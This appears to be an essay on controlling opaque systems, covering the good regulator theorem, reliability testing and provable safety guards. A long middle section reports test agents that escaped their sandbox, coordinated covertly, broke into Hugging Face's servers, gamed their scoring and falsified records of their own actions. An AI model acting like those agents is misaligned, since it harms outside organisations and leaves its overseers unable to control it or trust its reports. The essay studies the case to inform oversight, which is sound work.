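To prove this, suppose that in some state the controller sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Giving the response with the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy, so the controller is not optimal. For example, moving from a 60–40 split between two outcomes to a 70–30 split lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88. An optimal controller may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but it can use just one of them without any loss.

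The title is a much stronger claim than this. Conant and Ashby concede that other controllers may be just as successful without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". The word "model" is also misleading, because any function of the state qualifies. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole at whatever angle the player hits it. The simplest optimal player always holds the putter at the same angle, say 63 degrees. This constant angle counts as a function of the hole's position, but it contains no information about where the hole is. Thobani adds that a stricter theorem from control theory has a similar weakness, since a bicycle's suspension spring meets the theorem's definition of an internal model of the road.

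A regulator can be "optimal" in the theorem's sense and still be harmful, because the term means only that it keeps the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a home to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (177 Celsius). In the discussion of that essay, Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary thermostat senses only the room's temperature, not the disturbances that change it. Conant and Ashby knew about controllers that work by correcting errors, but considered them inferior because an error has to occur first. They preferred control like that of a cow in an icy wind, whose nervous system senses the cold at the skin and increases heat production before the blood cools. A house does not need this, because a brief error of one degree is harmless.

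Virgo and colleagues proved a repaired version of the theorem, in which an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently with what it senses. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. None of these theorems shows that people must understand a machine before they can control it. The example of the cow does illustrate that, in practice, somebody who must avoid even one error needs some way to anticipate it.

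### How much surviving the tests proves

Hillis trusted evolved flight software because it would have survived attacks by thousands of programs meant to crash it. A rule similar to the one for separate trials applies to software that runs continuously. If the failure rate is constant, T hours without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/T failures an hour.

Aviation authorities want failures that would probably destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand simulators running continuously would need 340 years. If a failure occurs and somebody corrects the program, the corrected version is strictly speaking a new program, and the count starts again.

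In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways to measure very low failure rates without an excessive amount of testing. One is to track how the gaps between failures lengthen as programmers remove faults, and extrapolate, but they found that this still takes too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions check one another. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independently, they would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that two versions fail independently at such low rates would also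 take too much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They asked what somebody with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On the simplest assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 99,000. A good record therefore supports confidence only over a period fairly short compared with the record.

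A supporter of Hillis could answer that his parasites would make dangerous situations far more common than in ordinary flight. If the tests made every dangerous situation a thousand times as frequent, three million hours of testing could replace three billion, and a thousand simulators could finish in about four months. But this speed-up applies only to situations that the parasites make more frequent. A failure that depends on something else, such as a sensor that slowly freezes over, would be no more likely to appear. Nobody could estimate the overall speed-up without knowing which situations are dangerous, which the tests were supposed to discover.

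The limit applies to hand-written software too. Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini were writing about ordinary programs, so their results give no reason to prefer Hillis's own code to code he had evolved. But hand-written software can be supported by other kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and a clear structure can show, for instance, that no fault in the passengers' film player can reach the controls. Some evolved designs allow such evidence as well. For example, anyone can check a small sorting network completely. For most evolved programs and trained networks, nobody knows how to produce it. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining different kinds of evidence would help with conventional software, but not enough to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

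Ronald and Sipper hold that only extremely rigorous testing can justify trusting a product that uses emergent techniques. They mention neural networks for reading handwriting that developed "surprising allergies" after they went on sale. Their advice works well for such products. If a robot has collected rubbish for 3,000 hours without knocking anybody over, in tests that resembled the office where it will work, it will probably knock somebody over less than once in 1,000 hours, which the office may find acceptable. The advice does not work where a single failure would be a catastrophe and the acceptable failure rate is tiny.

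### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems, though no person had told them to. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a partly independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

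The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to extract a hidden answer from a program. It was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The internal model was responsible for most of what followed.

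Some of the tasks had no solution, or none that any model could find. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on an internal software service that the agents shared only so that they could install programs. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

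The agents soon had a general way to produce the hidden answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them and to disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. Both efforts were unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had got its answer. Many agents kept working for days although they already had the answer that would have passed.

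The agents organised themselves in a way nobody had designed. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and objecting to a plan. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to gather information for the rest, and "recruiters" pressed agents to volunteer if they had little of their budget left. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and some refused to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

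Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI did not notice anything until 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual activity in its own systems. By then, agents had gained full control of a research cluster there. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, in a joint announcement with Hugging Face.

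OpenAI then locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. Under a new rule, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity that caused it.

### How much of it was emergence

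The coordinated attack fits most meanings of "emergent". It arose from interaction among agents working on separate tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the shared notes an "emergent" message board.

However, the tendencies behind it had precursors in training. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another, and it believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more frequent during the run, and that training had reinforced the cheating. A critic of emergent design could not have predicted a message board with recruiters, but could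 have predicted some specification gaming of this sort.

OpenAI's lapses were more ordinary. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, and late that month an internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced it to a test whose agents were using the software service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The service broke down under the load on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who dealt with the breakdown did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a series of signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

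Ashby's law helps to show where control failed. Seventy thousand messages in five days is about ten a minute, day and night, far more than a person could read, let alone answer. But OpenAI needed only one response, ending the test, which would have worked on 27 June as it did on 19 July. The company lacked somebody who recognised the situation and had clear authority to stop the test.

OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but had not connected them to these tests. It says that its current monitors, as of August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this claim benefits from hindsight. Monitors also depend on an honest record. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts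 that the investigators evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. As far as their reasoning shows, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people.

Another of OpenAI's findings supports the optimists. When it ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, without anyone having to explain the network's weights. Such instructions and software may not be enough on their own when agents can communicate, since one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

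According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. That seems fair, because better isolation or an earlier stop would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, and better training would have kept them from trying. But the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days on its premises, and OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say that the report mentions any important removals. METR wants independent investigators to establish in such cases whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour or whether it appeared suddenly, according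 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but no outsider has yet done so for this incident.

### Survival instead of correctness

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist David Ackley responded to worries about control by saying that "'correct' is a property of small systems" and that survivability would take its place in very large ones. He expected a future computer to put 99 per cent of its effort into monitoring itself and keeping itself running, leaving 1 per cent for the user's work. He thought people would judge a telephone system by how well it coped with the unexpected, and that a small share of a powerful system's effort would serve them better than the full effort of a correct but ignorant one.

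Ackley was right that nobody can write down the one correct response to every event in a large network. Control as defined here does not require that, only that outcomes stay within bounds. But survival is a poor choice of bound. A telephone network could keep itself running through a storm by dropping every emergency call, and its users would rightly call it broken. People therefore still have to say what the system must never do, and that list will include much of what Ackley meant by correctness. The agents in July were ingenious and persistent in unexpected circumstances, qualities he wanted.

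Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, later compared thinking machines with institutions. He points out that people built governments and companies to serve them, and that these have developed goals of their own that never exactly match their designers' intentions. Nobody fully understands or controls them. They still serve people, imperfectly, and people could not give them up, because seven billion people could not feed themselves without them. Hillis expects thinking machines to be like that, "only more so". But he also says they will be powerful enough to hurt people and will not always act in people's interests, and he calls designing human values into them a hard problem.

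Large organisations can be worth having even though no one fully controls them. Ashby remarked that even Hitler's control over Germany, measured by his capacity to regulate, amounted to one man-power. To the extent that large organisations stay within bounds, it is because of many partial controls, such as auditors, courts, elections and rival organisations.

Those controls developed over centuries, and they rely on features that machines may lack. Companies consist of people, who can refuse an order, tell a newspaper or go to prison. A company also usually needs months to do something new on a large scale, which gives others time to react. Some agents did refuse in July, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But hundreds of agents were attacking less than three days after the first message, and the outside controls consisted mainly of Hugging Face's security staff. "Only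 more so" could therefore understate the difference, unless the partial controls also become faster.

### A simple guard around an opaque machine

Engineers have another option, which is to leave the complicated part opaque and surround it with something simple enough to prove correct. Suppose that a trained network drives a train. A separate guard checks every τ seconds whether the train could still stop before the next red signal, and brakes if not. Let v be the speed, d the distance to the signal, b the greatest acceleration the engine can produce, and a the deceleration the brakes guarantee. The guard lets the network continue only if

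vτ + ½bτ² + (v + bτ)² / (2a) ≤ d.

The first two terms are the farthest the train can travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the highest speed it could reach by then. At 40 metres a second, with a check every second, b = 0.5 and a = 1 metre per second squared, the guard needs about 860 metres of clear track. If the condition holds, the train can still stop in time at the next check, whatever the network does in between. If the condition fails at that check, the guard brakes. The train therefore never passes a red signal, and the proof does not depend on how the network works.

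This is a controller in Virgo and colleagues' sense, because the train never leaves the set of states from which it can still stop. It also contains a model, though only of brakes and distances. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general form of the method, in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over whenever a more sophisticated one is about to take the system out of the region from which the simple one can recover it. The five-second pause that halted the fall in E-Mini prices during the Flash Crash used a cruder version of this principle and did not require anyone to know the cause of the fall.

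A guard also reduces the amount of testing needed. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that if the main system has a probability p of failing on a given occasion, and the guard has a probability q of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on that occasion is at most about p × q. They do not need to assume that two faulty programs fail independently, because a guard without faults never fails. If 30,000 faultless trials show that p is below one in 10,000, and engineers are 99.9 per cent sure of their proof that the guard has no faults, the chance that both fail is below about one in 10 million. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million trials. The weak point is the 99.9 per cent, which is the engineers' judgment rather than a measurement.

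The train is a favourable case because "do not pass a red signal" is easy to state and a stopped train is usually safe. For a plane, the guard would have to be a simple autopilot that can fly and land. For an assistant that answers letters, no formula separates a helpful reply from a harmful one, but a guard can still usefully enforce narrower limits, such as a maximum payment or a list of permitted recipients.

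The proof also depends on its assumptions, such as that the rails are not icy. A network that drives a train has no reason to interfere with the brakes, but a capable agent looking for a way round an obstacle may test every assumption behind the guard. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents got out through unknown faults in the shared software service, a large product from another company that was itself connected to the internet. That guard was complicated, and nobody had proved it correct. A machine with no physical connection to any network would have been much more like the train's brake, though less convenient for the researchers.

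### Keeping opaque designs out of critical jobs

Society could also refuse to use opaque designs where failure would be disastrous. Aviation came close to this with DO-178B, its 1992 software standard, which required developers of the most critical programs to trace the code back to stated requirements and remove code that served none. Evolved code too tangled to trace would not have passed, even if it flew the plane perfectly. Ralph Merkle, who was working on molecular machines at the time, wanted a stricter rule for his own field and thought international law should prevent such machines from evolving at all.

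Restricting opaque designs means giving up whatever they do better. If a trained network could recognise pedestrians more reliably than any program that people can specify, banning it from cars would lead to avoidable deaths. Specified designs can also be unsafe. Three faulty lines in a hand-written program disrupted the telephone system. The case for restriction is therefore strongest where a specified design already does the job well and an opaque one would do it only modestly better.

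A rule of this kind also has to define a critical use, and the incident in July shows how hard that is. Nobody would have listed a test of a research model as a critical use, because no plane, power station or customer depended on the result. The agents made it critical when they reached another company's servers. A rule for agents would have to account for everything they could reach if they left their task, including systems their owner had never heard of.
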